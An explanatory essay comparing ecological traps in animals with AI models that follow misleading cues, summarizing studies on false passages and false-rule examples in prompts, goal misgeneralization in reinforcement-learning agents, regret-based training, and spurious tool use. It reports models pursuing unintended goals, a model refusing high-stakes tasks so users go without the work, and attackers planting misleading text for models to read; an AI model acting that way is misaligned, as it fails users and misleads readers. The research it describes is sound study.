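A small change is sometimes enough to remove a trap. Male giant jewel beetles in Australia used to try to mate with brown beer bottles, whose bumpy glass resembled females, and ignored real females nearby. The problem ended when the manufacturer removed the bumps. Results are harder to attribute when managers do several things at once. Green turtle nests in Florida increased about a hundredfold after changes to lighting and other conservation measures, so the lighting changes may explain only part of the increase.

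Robertson and Blumstein recommend finding out which cue attracts the animals before choosing a remedy, and estimating how much the trap reduces survival or breeding. Removing an equal-preference trap may do little for a population declining mainly for other reasons. Managers also have to check that the animals have somewhere better to go.

Robertson and Blumstein suggest using nets to keep the grebes off commercial ponds. But natural wetlands have almost disappeared from Kloskowski's study area, so nets over every pond would leave the birds with hardly anywhere to breed. Farmers could net only the ponds with year-old carp, moving the nets whenever they changed the stock. They could also keep the same age of fish in each pond from year to year, so that a pond where grebes had bred well would be a good choice again.

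## AI models that follow misleading context or training cues

Red-necked grebes relied on what they remembered about a pond after the pond had changed. An AI language model's answers depend both on what it learned during training and on the text a user gives it, so it can make the opposite mistake of following the new text when what it learned earlier was right.

### In-context and in-weight learning

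Most language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A network's behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights, which training adjusts to reduce errors. In-weight learning is whatever the network stores in its weights during training. In-context learning is its adjustment to examples or other text in the prompt (its input text), without changing the weights. For example, a model that sees three French words in a prompt, each followed by its English translation, may translate a fourth without being told to.

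*An Evolutionary Perspective on Modes of Learning in Transformers* (Ku, Griffiths and Chan, 2025) compares in-weight learning to genetic evolution and in-context learning to plasticity. Like a water flea that grows a helmet only when it detects a predator, a transformer with fixed weights gives different answers to different prompts. Changing conditions and reliable cues favour this flexibility in organisms. To test whether they also do so in transformers, the researchers trained small four-layer transformers for 50,000 steps on two tasks, varying the reliability of the cues and the stability of the environment separately.

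One task was to predict a point on a sine curve after seeing ten other points from it. Random noise in those points made the prompt less reliable. The curve's height and position changed from one training step to the next, a lot in changing environments and only a little in stable ones. In a stable environment, a model could store the curve in its weights and ignore the prompt.

The other task used 1,623 handwritten characters, each with a hidden label of 0 or 1. The prompt showed two labelled characters, including the one being asked about, and each label shown was correct with probability *r*. Each character kept its true label from one step to the next with probability γ, so the correlation between its successive true labels was 2γ − 1. The same kind of autocorrelation limits how far ahead a fetus could forecast its food supply.

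To find out which source a trained model relied on, Ku and colleagues gave it prompts from an unrelated task, so that the prompt and the weights pointed to different answers. They measured the model's error against the answer implied by the prompt (*E*_ICL) and against the answer implied by the training environment (*E*_IWL), and calculated

preference for context = *E*_IWL / (*E*_ICL + *E*_IWL).

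If a model's error is 0.1 against the prompt's answer and 0.9 against the environment's, the score is 0.9. A score near 1 means the model relies on context, and a score near 0 means it relies on its weights.

The results mostly matched the biology. Models relied on context when the environment changed and the prompts were reliable, and on their weights when the environment was stable. In the character task, the reliability of the prompt mattered most until the correlation between successive labels reached about 0.95. At that value, a label lasts 40 steps on average. Each step contained 128 questions, so if all characters were equally common, each would come up about once every 13 steps. A model would see a label about three times before it changed, which leaves little time to store it in its weights.

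The exception was the character task with perfectly reliable prompts, where models kept using context even when the labels never changed. The prompt and the weights were then both always right, so by the cue-reliability threshold, even a small penalty for using the prompt should have led models to rely on their weights. Ku and colleagues suggest that using context may carry almost no penalty for a transformer, or that memorizing 1,623 labels may be too hard to be worthwhile.

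Difficulty also affected which source the models used first. With prompts that were not perfectly reliable, models in a stable character environment started with context and gradually shifted to their weights. Ku and colleagues compare this to genetic assimilation, in which a plastic response becomes fixed. In the classic example, Waddington exposed fruit fly pupae to heat and bred only from those whose wing veins changed. Eventually the changed wings appeared without any heat. In the sine task, with a fairly stable environment, the models instead started with their weights and shifted to context. One average curve is easy to store, whereas working out a new curve from ten points requires a more complex procedure, which took longer to develop. When the researchers cut the number of characters to 100, which made the labels easier to memorize, the models in the character task also started with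 their weights and turned to context later.

Because the test prompts contradicted the model's training environment, the score also shows which models would follow a false cue. This is an inference, since Ku and colleagues measured preference and treated neither answer as a mistake. If it holds, the most easily misled models are those trained in changing environments with reliable prompts, where following context had worked best. Prey that could once easily tell safe animals from dangerous ones were similarly vulnerable to harmless newcomers.

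### False statements about facts

Ordinary text is a changing environment with fairly reliable cues. Topic, language and style differ between documents, but the first half of a document is a good guide to the second. If the results from small transformers carry over to large language models, those models should rely heavily on context. They should rely more on their weights for well-known facts, which stay the same across documents.

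There is strong evidence that AI models rely heavily on context. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put one false sentence in front of each of 450 questions, mostly about creative works, such as who directed a film. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 98.4% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%.

These figures overstate how easy the models are to deceive. Some of the films were so obscure that a model may not have known the answer anyway. A user who states something and then asks about it may also want an answer based on the statement. Small changes to the prompt had large effects. When the false sentence was presented as a new source after the model had already answered, Claude followed it 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. With an instruction to use their own knowledge, the models followed the false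 sentence less often, between 6% and 71% of the time depending on the model.

When the false sentence came alone, most models followed it about as often for well-known facts as for obscure ones. How well known the fact was did matter when the model had already answered. In that case, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick followed the false sentence for 84.6% of the most obscure subjects but only 53.8% of the most famous ones.

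Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *When to Trust Context*, found that prior knowledge also protected models when the error was large. They first measured what a model knew by asking it each question 32 times without a passage. Then they asked again with a passage in which they had changed a date or other detail, such as the year of a census in an Iranian village. On questions the model had answered correctly at least 85% of the time, it quickly stopped following the passage as the error grew, but on those it had rarely or never answered correctly, it followed the passage more than 70% of the time even when the error was enormous. A false film director sounds as plausible as the real one, which may be why fame offered little protection against a single false sentence.

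Zhou and colleagues also measured how often models would be right if they ignored the false passages and used only what they had learned in training. Comparing the two figures separates errors caused by the false passages from errors caused by missing knowledge.

| Model | Correct with a true passage | Correct with a false passage | Correct from own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 99% | 9% | 32% |
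| GPT-4o | 99% | 42% | 50% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 100% | 16% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 99% | 43% | 48% |

The false passages reduced Claude Haiku's accuracy by 32 percentage points, but Claude Sonnet's by only 5. True passages, on the other hand, roughly doubled the accuracy of both. If *T* is a model's accuracy with a true passage, *F* with a false one and *K* from its own knowledge, then using the passages pays when the share of true ones exceeds

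(*K* − *F*) / (*T* − *F*).

If each model knows as much about one set of questions as the other, this share is 38% for Claude Haiku, 25% for GPT-3.5, 14% for GPT-4o and 8% for Claude Sonnet. Reading the passages would therefore improve accuracy even if most of them were false. The calculation treats all wrong answers as equally harmful, but a confident error from a document could be worse than an obvious guess.

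A defence against false passages can also lower accuracy on true ones. Zhou and colleagues had one copy of a model defend the passage, a second argue against it without seeing it, and a third judge the debate. This raised Claude Haiku's accuracy with false passages from 16% to 50% and lowered its accuracy with true ones from 100% to 95%. The debate would therefore raise Haiku's overall accuracy if more than about 11% of passages were false. Claude Sonnet gained 5 points with false passages and lost 8 with true ones, so about 61% of passages would have to be false before the debate helped.

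### Models that know better

A trap requires a better option to be available, so the clearest test uses only questions that the model can answer correctly. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, started with 150 exam-style questions in psychology, economics and health. They kept the 86 that had a plausible wrong answer and that all five models tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, answered correctly at least 80% of the time. They then wrote documents that supported the wrong answers.

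Given such a document, the models usually chose the wrong answer. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept to the right answer most often, while the Gemini model behaved more like the two models whose weights are public. FaithEval, an older benchmark whose false claims are more obvious, misled the models less. The psychology documents misled them most, and the models were also least likely to point out a problem with those documents.

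Every prompt included a document that conflicted with what the model had learned, but only about a third of responses mentioned the conflict. Those that did were much more likely to give the right answer. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Gemini and the two downloadable models mentioned the conflict considerably more often there than in the answer itself. Many chat programs hide the reasoning, so a user could easily miss the warning.

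Luo and colleagues also gave the models more realistic tasks, such as updating a personal blog or drafting an official leaflet from a false document. They expected a careful model to refuse more often and raise more objections when the stakes were higher. No model did so in every comparison. Claude Sonnet 5 refused high-stakes tasks more often than the others, while GPT-5.4 usually did the task but corrected the false claim more often. Either response would protect the reader, but a refusal leaves the user without the leaflet.

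People can also plant misleading text in web pages or documents that a model will read. If models stop following the text, people can change it, much as cuckoos can evolve different eggs when hosts start rejecting the old ones.

### Examples that teach a false rule

A false rule with several consistent examples is a stronger cue than a single claim. In *When Context Misleads*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a test of this called FakeContext-Bench, with 3,500 questions based on 700 false theories in seven subjects, from physics to history. They took 200 of the theories from pseudoscience on the internet and made up the rest in the same style.

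In one example, the user claims to have discovered that the force on a moving object is its mass times its final velocity, divided by time. Three worked examples follow this rule. The user then asks for the actual average force on a 4 kg object that speeds up from 12 to 18 metres per second in 3 seconds. Force depends on the change in velocity, so the right answer is 4 × (18 − 12) / 3 = 8 newtons. The false rule gives 4 × 18 / 3 = 24 newtons.

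| Model | Correct answer | Answer from the false rule | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 39% | 53% | 8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 37% | 55% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 33% | 57% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13% | 82% | 5% |

Li and colleagues did not test any Claude models, and OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, so the table does not rank the best systems available.

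Answers that follow the false rule may also not always be mistakes. The question asks for the "actual" force, but the user has already said that the new theory describes real objects and has worked through three examples. A helpful tutor might answer 8 and explain why, while someone who read the prompt as an exercise in the user's theory would answer 24. The test is better evidence that models readily follow examples than that they accept the theory behind them.

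The examples misled the models more than the statement of the theory did. In Alibaba's Qwen3 models, removing the examples raised the share of correct answers by about 30 percentage points, while removing only the statement raised it by about 8. (These shares leave out answers that matched neither rule.) Larger Qwen3 models were better at learning from examples in general, but slightly worse at resisting false ones. Between the smallest and largest models tested, the score on an ordinary test of in-context learning rose from 45% to 72%, while the share of correct answers on FakeContext-Bench fell from 28% to 24%.

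Training a model to learn better from examples had a similar drawback. Li and colleagues tried a method called MetaICL, which gives a model practice on many tasks with worked examples. It improved ordinary in-context learning in all four models they tested, but also made them more likely to follow false rules. In the worst case, a small Llama model, the share of correct answers fell from 20.5% to 4.3%.

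Examples in a prompt influence a model less when their labels contradict the usual meanings of words. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) gave eight small models examples with swapped labels, such as negative film reviews marked "positive". An 8-billion-parameter Llama model classified 92.5% of reviews correctly after eight correct examples. After eight swapped ones, it classified 47.4% correctly and followed the swapped labels on the other 52.6%, so the examples lowered its accuracy without reliably teaching it the new rule.

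Krishna Kumar's headline finding, that the models were never correct while following the swapped labels, is true by definition, because the correct and swapped labels always differ. The accuracy figures are more informative, and they fit earlier work by Wei and colleagues, in which very large models could learn swapped labels but small ones could not. A model that is better at in-context learning can therefore be easier to mislead.

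Inconsistent examples seem to cause a different kind of difficulty. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) tested a model that writes out its reasoning, using film reviews with varying numbers of wrong labels. The reasoning was longest when 75% of the labels were wrong, and shorter when all of them were. Labels that are all wrong still follow a consistent rule, and a few correct ones may be enough to make that rule harder to work out.

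Developers can train models to judge whether a rule applies. Li and colleagues gave models pairs of prompts with the same question and the same right answer. In one pair, the first prompt's examples count letters correctly, while the second's add one to every count under a rule described as a private proposal nobody has adopted. The model has to count correctly in both cases. This training raised the share of correct answers on FakeContext-Bench from 24% to 37% in the largest Qwen3 model and from 20.5% to 43% in the small Llama model, and also improved ordinary in-context learning. It made no real difference to a smaller Qwen3 model's resistance to misleading context. Stronger versions of the training did improve that model's resistance, but weakened its ability to learn from good examples.

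### Goals that only matched in training

A model can also learn a misleading cue during training and keep responding to it later. The best-known demonstrations use reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent tries actions and training strengthens those that earn reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, usually ignoring the coin.

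This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. It differs from ordinary incompetence, in which an agent in an unfamiliar level would get stuck or die. The agent kept its skills but used them to reach the wrong place, much as a mayfly that lays its eggs on a road can still find a surface that polarizes light and lay eggs on it.

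In one variation by Langosco and colleagues, an agent that had learned to find a yellow line in a maze had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time. In another, an agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which required a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where collecting every key made sense. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it still tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests, which only delayed its reward.

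In CoinRun, putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels made the agent much more likely to go to it in the test.

### Looking for the levels that reveal the mistake

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why a few training levels that separate the cue from the goal are not always enough to teach a model the goal. Suppose a simulated mouse earns 1 for reaching a piece of cheese, which is in the top left corner of the maze in 99% of training levels. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 of average reward. Training rarely finds the best behaviour, so it may settle on this one. If the cheese is away from the corner in 90% of later levels, the same mouse could lose 0.9. A trap that covers a small part of a species' range can persist for a similar reason.

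One solution is to train the agent on the levels where it has the highest regret, which is the difference between the best achievable reward and the reward the agent gets.

A second program, the adversary, chooses levels where the agent has high regret, and the agent learns to reduce that regret. A mouse that ignores the cheese has no regret when the cheese is in the corner, but a lot when it is elsewhere. The adversary therefore keeps choosing levels with the cheese elsewhere until the mouse learns to look for it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if an agent's worst-case regret is within a small amount ε of the minimum, its reward will be within ε of the best possible on any later mix of the same levels. Ordinary training on average reward doesn't guarantee this.

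In practice, the adversary must find the revealing levels and estimate the best achievable reward, and it can fail at either. The researchers compared ordinary and regret-based training in three simple mazes, where revealing levels made up between 0.001% and 10% of the underlying supply.

| Task | What training rewards | Misleading goal | Revealing levels that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
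| Cheese in the corner | Reaching the cheese | Reaching the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reaching the cheese | Reaching the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Opening chests | Collecting keys | About 10% |

In the corner task, every regret-based method worked when 1% of levels were revealing. The strongest method worked in all three tasks even at the lowest share, but it relied on an algorithm that calculated the best achievable reward exactly, which is rarely possible outside a simple maze. A more realistic version estimated this reward from the highest reward the agent had ever earned on a level. In the task with keys and chests, this version did worse than ordinary training. When chests are rare, an agent seldom earns a high reward by luck, so the method underestimated the best achievable reward and the adversary neglected the revealing levels.

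The approach also assumes that developers can create levels that reveal the model's mistakes, and can reward the right behaviour in them. They do not need to know the misleading goal in advance, but they cannot correct a mistake that no available level would reveal.

### Searching the web for a sum

Language models can also learn misleading cues through reinforcement learning. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model that could search the web or run code. Its training set contained 500 factual questions, for which searching helps, and 500 mathematics problems, for which code is more useful. They added an irrelevant cue to every factual question, such as a label that looked like part of a web index. They then tested the model on mathematics problems with and without the cue.

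| Cue | Searches on harder problems: without cue | With cue | Searches on school problems: without cue | With cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to mark the final answer with tags | 1.7% | 23.4% | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Web-index label | 2.7% | 22.6% | 0.9% | 40.1% |
| Tag marked "reference" | 1.8% | 9.5% | 1.2% | 21.3% |

On school problems, the web-index label led to many more searches but reduced accuracy only from 84.4% to 83.0%. The instruction about tags was associated with a larger drop, from 93.4% to 81.6%. Checking only final answers would therefore miss the problem in some cases.

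The cue was unnecessary even in training, because the question itself showed whether a search would help. The model probably learned to respond to the cue because nothing in its training penalized a pointless search as long as the answer was right.

When the mathematics problems included cues that looked like computer code, the model did not develop a comparable habit of running code for factual questions. Yang and colleagues think this is because it never learned the mathematics task properly. During training, its accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but hardly changed on mathematics. The meaning of the cue also mattered. When the researchers added the code-like cues to factual questions instead, unnecessary searches rose by at most 3.5 percentage points. A model seems to develop a shortcut only when it has learned a skill and the cue already suggests that skill.

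The researchers also varied how consistently the instruction about tags appeared with factual questions. When 80% of the training questions with this cue were factual, the cue increased searches on the harder mathematics problems by 11.7 percentage points. At 70%, it had no effect. The threshold looks sharp, but its exact position is uncertain because each result comes from a single training run.

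Yang and colleagues removed the habit by having another model judge whether each tool use was necessary and deducting half a point for each unnecessary one. The trained model then searched on at most 0.3% of mathematics problems, with or without the cue, and its accuracy did not fall. The penalty is only as reliable as the judge, which might itself respond to misleading cues.

### How much evolution can explain about AI

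Ku and colleagues compare transformers with organisms because both face the problem of how to use past and present information when conditions change, but they do not claim that the two work alike. The comparison correctly predicted most of the results in small transformers, but not that the models would keep using perfectly reliable prompts in a stable environment. They may do so because using context has little downside for them.

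Organisms and models also differ in what happens after a mistake. Natural selection acts against a response that traps animals. When a false document misleads a language model, the harm falls on the user, and the model's weights stay the same unless its developers retrain it. Retraining can be much faster than evolution. Developers can penalize a particular habit, as Yang and colleagues did, or deliberately create the rare situations in which a cue fails, which natural selection cannot do. But they still have to notice the problem, and a correction can weaken useful responses to good context.

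Writers on AI disagree about whether evolution tells us anything about training beyond such comparisons. Langosco and colleagues give humans as an example of goal misgeneralization. Evolution favoured people who left many descendants, yet most people care more about food or love than about how many they leave. They also cite work by Singh and colleagues suggesting that a learner with limited experience can earn more of the intended reward by pursuing a simpler substitute. If so, training for a difficult goal may often produce a model that pursues something else that went with the goal during training.

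Others argue that natural selection and AI training are too different for one to be evidence about the other. Natural selection changes genes, which influence behaviour mainly by building a brain that then learns for itself. Training directly changes the network that produces the behaviour, many thousands of times, using examples and rewards that developers choose and can revise. On this view, the human taste for rich food developed without anyone supervising the learning, so it is a poor guide to what happens when developers supervise training.

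The CoinRun agent shows that goal misgeneralization can happen under supervision, so that claim does not depend on the analogy with human evolution. It does not show how often this happens in large models, whose training is far more varied than a video game. Experiments on those models are a better way to find out than human evolution, which is a single case with a very different kind of learner.

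## What the cases have in common and where they differ

| Case | Cue | What changed | Who gains from the error | When the harm shows | Can the response be reversed? | What ended or eased the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayflies on roads | Horizontally polarized light | Cue: asphalt produces it too | No one | After the only laying | No | Less polarizing surfaces, in tests |
| Young African penguins | Cold, plankton-rich water | Outcome: the fish disappeared | No one | Over weeks or months | Apparently, in birds that survive | Nothing so far |
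| Great tits at the Hoge Veluwe | Warmth in early spring | Timing: caterpillars peak too soon after it | No one | About a month after laying | Not until next year | A pause in late-spring warming |
| Reed warblers with cuckoos | Eggs, gapes and begging calls | Cue: cuckoos imitate it | The cuckoo | When the cuckoo hatches | Yes, egg rejection varies with the risk | Fewer cuckoos |
| People exposed to the Dutch famine | Poor nutrition before birth | Outcome: food became plentiful | No one | Mostly in middle age | Probably not | Nothing: the effects outlasted the famine |
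| Checkerspots in Nevada | Signs of plantain | Outcome: grass shaded the plants | No one | Within weeks, after the female has laid | Only over generations | Extinction, then recolonization |
| Northern quolls and cane toads | Frog-like prey | Cue: toads resemble frogs | No one | At once, but often fatally | Yes, if the quoll survives | Inherited avoidance in some populations |
| Language models given false text | Statements and examples in the prompt | Cue: false text resembles true text | Sometimes the writer of the text | When a user relies on the answer | Yes, with the next prompt | Training and instructions, in part |

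The mayflies, warblers, quolls and language models each face something misleading that resembles something still worth responding to. Telling the two apart more reliably would therefore help them, at least until the imitation improved. It would help the penguins less, because the water seems to have the same properties as when it held sardines. They will stay trapped unless they come to prefer different water or the fish return.

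Only the cuckoo and some writers of false text gain from the error itself, so only they have a reason to make the cue more convincing. People gain from the causes of some other traps, which affects how hard those traps are to remove. The owner of a solar panel loses little if mayflies stop landing on it, but a fishing crew loses part of its catch if a government restricts fishing to help penguins.

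How easily an animal escapes a trap depends less on how fast it gets feedback than on whether it survives the mistake, can connect the harm with its choice, and faces the same choice again. Quolls get the fastest feedback in the table, but it often kills them. A great tit may breed again next year, but by then the spring may be different.

Where the traps eased, it was mostly because conditions changed rather than because the animals corrected themselves. Evolution can be too slow to help. According to *Will human influences on evolutionary dynamics in the wild pervade the Anthropocene?* (Pelletier and Coltman, 2018), large laboratory populations of yeast need about 25 generations to adapt to conditions that would otherwise wipe them out. That many generations would take great tits about 50 years and checkerspots 25, but the checkerspots had only two years. However, researchers are more likely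 to notice traps that last, so traps that animals quickly learn or evolve to avoid are probably missing from the record.

### Who is most at risk

Hale and colleagues divide the risk into four parts: how likely an animal is to encounter a trap, how likely it is to choose it, how much harm follows, and how well the species can withstand that harm. The first two depend partly on how the animal searches.

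*An overview of ecological traps in marine ecosystems* (Swearer, Morris and colleagues, 2021) contrasts two ways that animals search for a site. Some inspect one site at a time and settle in the first that is good enough. Larvae that cannot feed while they drift become more likely to accept a poor site as time runs out. Other animals compare several sites and take the one that seems best.

Comparing sites is useful when cues are reliable, but it makes a severe trap more dangerous. Suppose that 10% of sites are traps and that an animal always prefers a trap to a good site. If it inspects one site, it has a 10% chance of ending up in a trap. The chance rises to 41% (1 − 0.9⁵) if it compares five sites and to 65% if it compares ten. In an equal-preference trap, the chance stays at 10% however many sites the animal compares, because it picks among them at random.

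According to Swearer and colleagues, species that evolve slowly, learn little or have few young are the most vulnerable once in a trap. They also note that people have deliberately set such traps for centuries. Octopuses like to shelter in holes, for example, and a Roman mosaic shows fishers catching them in pots.

### How many traps researchers have found

Robertson and Hutto searched for ecological traps in 2006 and found 45 papers that claimed to show one or that others had cited as showing one. Only eight had a reasonable measure of preference, while 18 relied on the density of animals or nests. The five that met all three of Robertson and Hutto's criteria covered mayflies on asphalt, dragonflies on oil slicks, and three songbirds: indigo buntings at artificial forest edges, blackcaps in plantations of an introduced tree, and chestnut-collared longspurs in fields of an introduced plant.

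Even this short list is open to question. Robertson and Hutto rate the mayfly experiments as strong evidence, although the experiments did not include real water. The blackcap and longspur studies lacked replication.

Ten years later, Hale and Swearer (2016) systematically reviewed the field in *Ecological traps*. They asked which animals and regions researchers had studied, how strongly traps affected preference and fitness, how sound the methods were, and whether researchers had considered what was needed to judge effects on populations. They found that researchers had mostly studied behaviour in a few nearby habitat patches. Swearer and colleagues, citing this review, say that most of the work concerned birds in Europe and North America.

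A study of a few neighbouring patches can show that animals have a harmful preference, but not how much of the population it affects. The share affected also depends on how much trap habitat the region contains and how animals move between patches. Some biologists define a trap by its effect on the population, as a preferred habitat poor enough to cause decline. Most of these studies could not have shown a trap by that definition.

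For the sea, Swearer and colleagues counted 518 studies of how animals respond to human-caused change, such as pollution, fishing and new structures.

| Marine studies | Number |
|---|---|
| All studies of responses to human-caused change | 518 |
| Measured preference in some way | 268 |
| Measured both preference and fitness | About 88 |
| Tested preference by experiment and measured survival or reproduction directly | 18 |
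| Of these 18: consistent with a trap | 6 |
| Of these 18: animals chose the better habitat | 7 |
| Of these 18: no difference in fitness, or an unclear one | 5 |

This is a better basis for an estimate than Robertson and Hutto's list, because studies did not have to claim a trap to be included. Of the 18 strongest studies, a third had results that fitted a trap. The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval would be about 16% to 56% even if the studies were a random sample of marine habitats. They probably were not, since researchers tend to study places where they suspect a problem. Swearer and colleagues conclude that marine traps may be common but have received little study. Before this review, they knew of only one clear demonstration, the penguins, and two studies that had looked for traps, at fish farms and wind farms, and found none.

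*What do we know (and need to know)* (2021) reviewed 38 papers on 29 species in and around cities, combining 646 effect sizes. On average, urban habitat was safe rather than a trap. Many species preferred it, and their fitness there was at least as high as elsewhere. The results varied widely and depended partly on how researchers had measured preference and fitness. Species that avoid cities or have disappeared from them may also be under-represented, which would make cities look safer than they are.

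Robertson and Blumstein stress that traps affect many kinds of behaviour and all major groups of animals, and so could matter for biodiversity worldwide. Even so, traps may account for only a small share of the choices animals make.

### Why the counts could be too high or too low

Using density to measure preference can make a habitat look like an evolutionary trap when it isn't one. *Density dependent habitat selection in response to habitat loss* illustrates this with surveys of a damselfish on reefs in Papua New Guinea that starfish had damaged. Adults hardly ever used dead coral colonies on reefs where fewer than half were dead, but they occupied as many dead colonies as live ones where more than three-quarters were dead. On these worst reefs, the remaining live colonies held more than twice as many fish per square metre as those on healthy reefs, and some fish had apparently moved to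 dead coral to avoid crowding. A diver who surveyed only the worst reefs might wrongly conclude that the fish liked live and dead coral equally.

Density can also hide a real trap. If many animals move into a habitat and die there, a later count may find few of them, making it look as if they avoid the habitat.

Selective publication makes traps seem more common, because a harmful preference is a more striking result than a sensible one. Failing to detect real traps makes them seem rarer. In a hypothetical example, researchers investigate 100 suspected traps, of which 20 are real. They detect 60% of the real ones and wrongly report a trap in 5% of the others, which gives 12 correct findings and 4 false alarms. If they published everything, 16% of studies would report a trap, below the true 20%. If they published 80% of the positive results and 30% of the negative ones, the published share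 would be 34%. Nobody knows the real rates, so it is hard to say which effect is larger in the literature.

Traps are hard to detect because researchers need good data on both preference and fitness. *Nonideal nest box selection by tree swallows breeding in farmlands* (Courtois, Garant and colleagues, 2021) is based on ten years of data from 400 nest boxes in Quebec. The researchers identified which features made birds prefer a box, then tested whether those features were associated with breeding success. Few research groups can keep up such a study, and it would be even harder with animals that do not use boxes.

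### How often plastic responses do harm

A plastic response can be harmful without creating a trap, for example by making an animal grow into a slightly worse shape. Biologists have therefore also asked how often plasticity changes organisms in the wrong direction in new conditions.

*Rapid genomic convergent evolution in experimental populations of Trinidadian guppies (Poecilia reticulata)* describes how waterfalls in Trinidad keep large predatory fish out of the upper streams, where male guppies are more colourful and females have fewer, larger young. Biologists have moved guppies from streams with many predators to streams with few. In *Convergent evolution of coloration in experimental introductions of the guppy (Poecilia reticulata)*, Dick, Hinh and colleagues (2018) found that colour patterns in four such populations evolved in similar ways under similar tree cover. When evolution repeats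 itself like this, its direction is a reasonable sign of what selection favours.

In *Non-adaptive plasticity potentiates rapid adaptive evolution of gene expression in nature* (2015), Ghalambor, Hoke and colleagues used that direction to judge plasticity. They measured gene activity in the brains of guppies from the original population, raised with and without signs of predators, and then measured how it had evolved in the transplanted populations after three or four generations. The transplanted populations had evolved in parallel in 135 gene transcripts. For 89% of these, the plastic change in the original population was in the opposite direction to the evolved change. They concluded that plasticity had mostly been harmful at first, which had strengthened selection and sped up adaptation.

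Mallard, Jakšić and Schlötterer (2018) objected, in *Contesting the evidence for non-adaptive plasticity*, that such a pattern can be a statistical artefact. Let *A* be the measured activity of a gene in original fish raised with signs of predators, *B* in original fish raised without them, and *C* in transplanted fish raised without them. Then

plastic change = *B* − *A*

evolved change = *C* − *B*.

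If a measurement error makes *B* too high, the plastic change looks too large and the evolved change too small. The two therefore tend to have opposite signs even if nothing has really changed. With independent, normally distributed errors of equal size, their correlation is −0.5, and the signs differ for two-thirds of genes. Choosing the genes that seem to have evolved most makes this worse. Among genes whose apparent evolved change is two standard deviations from zero, the signs differ 88% of the time.

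That is an extreme case, because it assumes no real evolution. But the problem remains even when two transplanted populations show the same change, if researchers compare both with the same original fish. Using separate groups of original fish for the two calculations would solve it. Ghalambor and colleagues defended their conclusion in a reply.

The pattern extends beyond guppies. *Evolutionary adaptations to new environments generally reverse plastic phenotypic changes* (Ho and Zhang, 2018) compared gene activity across several evolution experiments. In nearly all the experiments, later genetic changes reversed plastic changes more often than they reinforced them.

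However, reversal is weak evidence of harm. Suppose the best level of a gene's activity rises from 0 to 5, and plasticity raises the actual level from 0 to 8. Evolution then brings it back down to 5, which counts as a reversal. But the plastic response had still moved the gene closer to the best level, from 5 units away to 3, and may have kept the organism alive in the meantime. Some of the guppy genes could have overshot in the same way. None of these studies measured how each gene's activity affected fitness.

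Other studies find more benefit. *Adaptive phenotypic plasticity contributes to divergence between lake and river populations* reports that young cichlid fish from river parents did as well in ponds of lake water as young from lake parents. Their body shape had shifted partway toward that of lake fish. *Phenotypic Plasticity in Arabidopsis thaliana Is Fitness‐Neutral, and Costs Are Lacking* (Shamsid‐Deen and Whitney, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 31 plant transplant studies in which 69% of plastic responses were adaptive. That analysis counted a response as adaptive if it made plants more like the local residents, without checking whether the plants left more offspring. The residents may not have been perfectly adapted either.

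Shamsid-Deen and Whitney measured offspring directly. They grew 1,008 thale cress plants from 21 genetically distinct lines, with or without fertilizer, competing ryegrass and a caterpillar that ate one leaf. If plasticity were adaptive, lines whose traits responded more should have produced more seeds, or at least a steadier number across conditions. The more responsive lines did neither, but plasticity had no detectable penalty either. The researchers conclude that plasticity was neutral for these traits and conditions.

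With 21 lines, though, a correlation has to be at least about 0.43 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm. The main measure also averaged the strength of each line's response over all the traits, so useful plasticity in one trait could have cancelled out harmful plasticity in another. The competitors and poor soil in the study were also hardly new to thale cress, whereas a trap usually needs a cue or an outcome that selection has not yet acted on.

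Shamsid-Deen and Whitney also cite a meta-analysis of 536 estimates in which plasticity carried a penalty no more often than fixed development did. If this penalty, *c* in the reliability threshold, is usually close to zero, following a cue only has to be slightly better than a good fixed response to be worthwhile. Organisms may then rely on cues that would become harmful if they lost only a little reliability.

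These studies cannot be combined into a single estimate of how often plasticity does harm, because they measure different things. Most of the plant evidence also comes from conditions like those the plants evolved in, where plasticity should appear most beneficial.

### Mistakes that may pay later

Some biologists think researchers are too quick to call behaviour a mistake. Mensah, Freitas and colleagues (2026) argue that the label often means only that an animal did something its observer did not expect. They recommend first assuming that such behaviour has no effect on fitness, then testing whether it helps or harms.

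The rewards of a behaviour can come late. Young prairie voles that care for another female's pups seem to waste effort, but their own pups later grow faster. The effect of a behaviour can also depend on how common it is. Male regent honeyeaters that sang a shortened song found fewer mates at first, but did better as the song spread.

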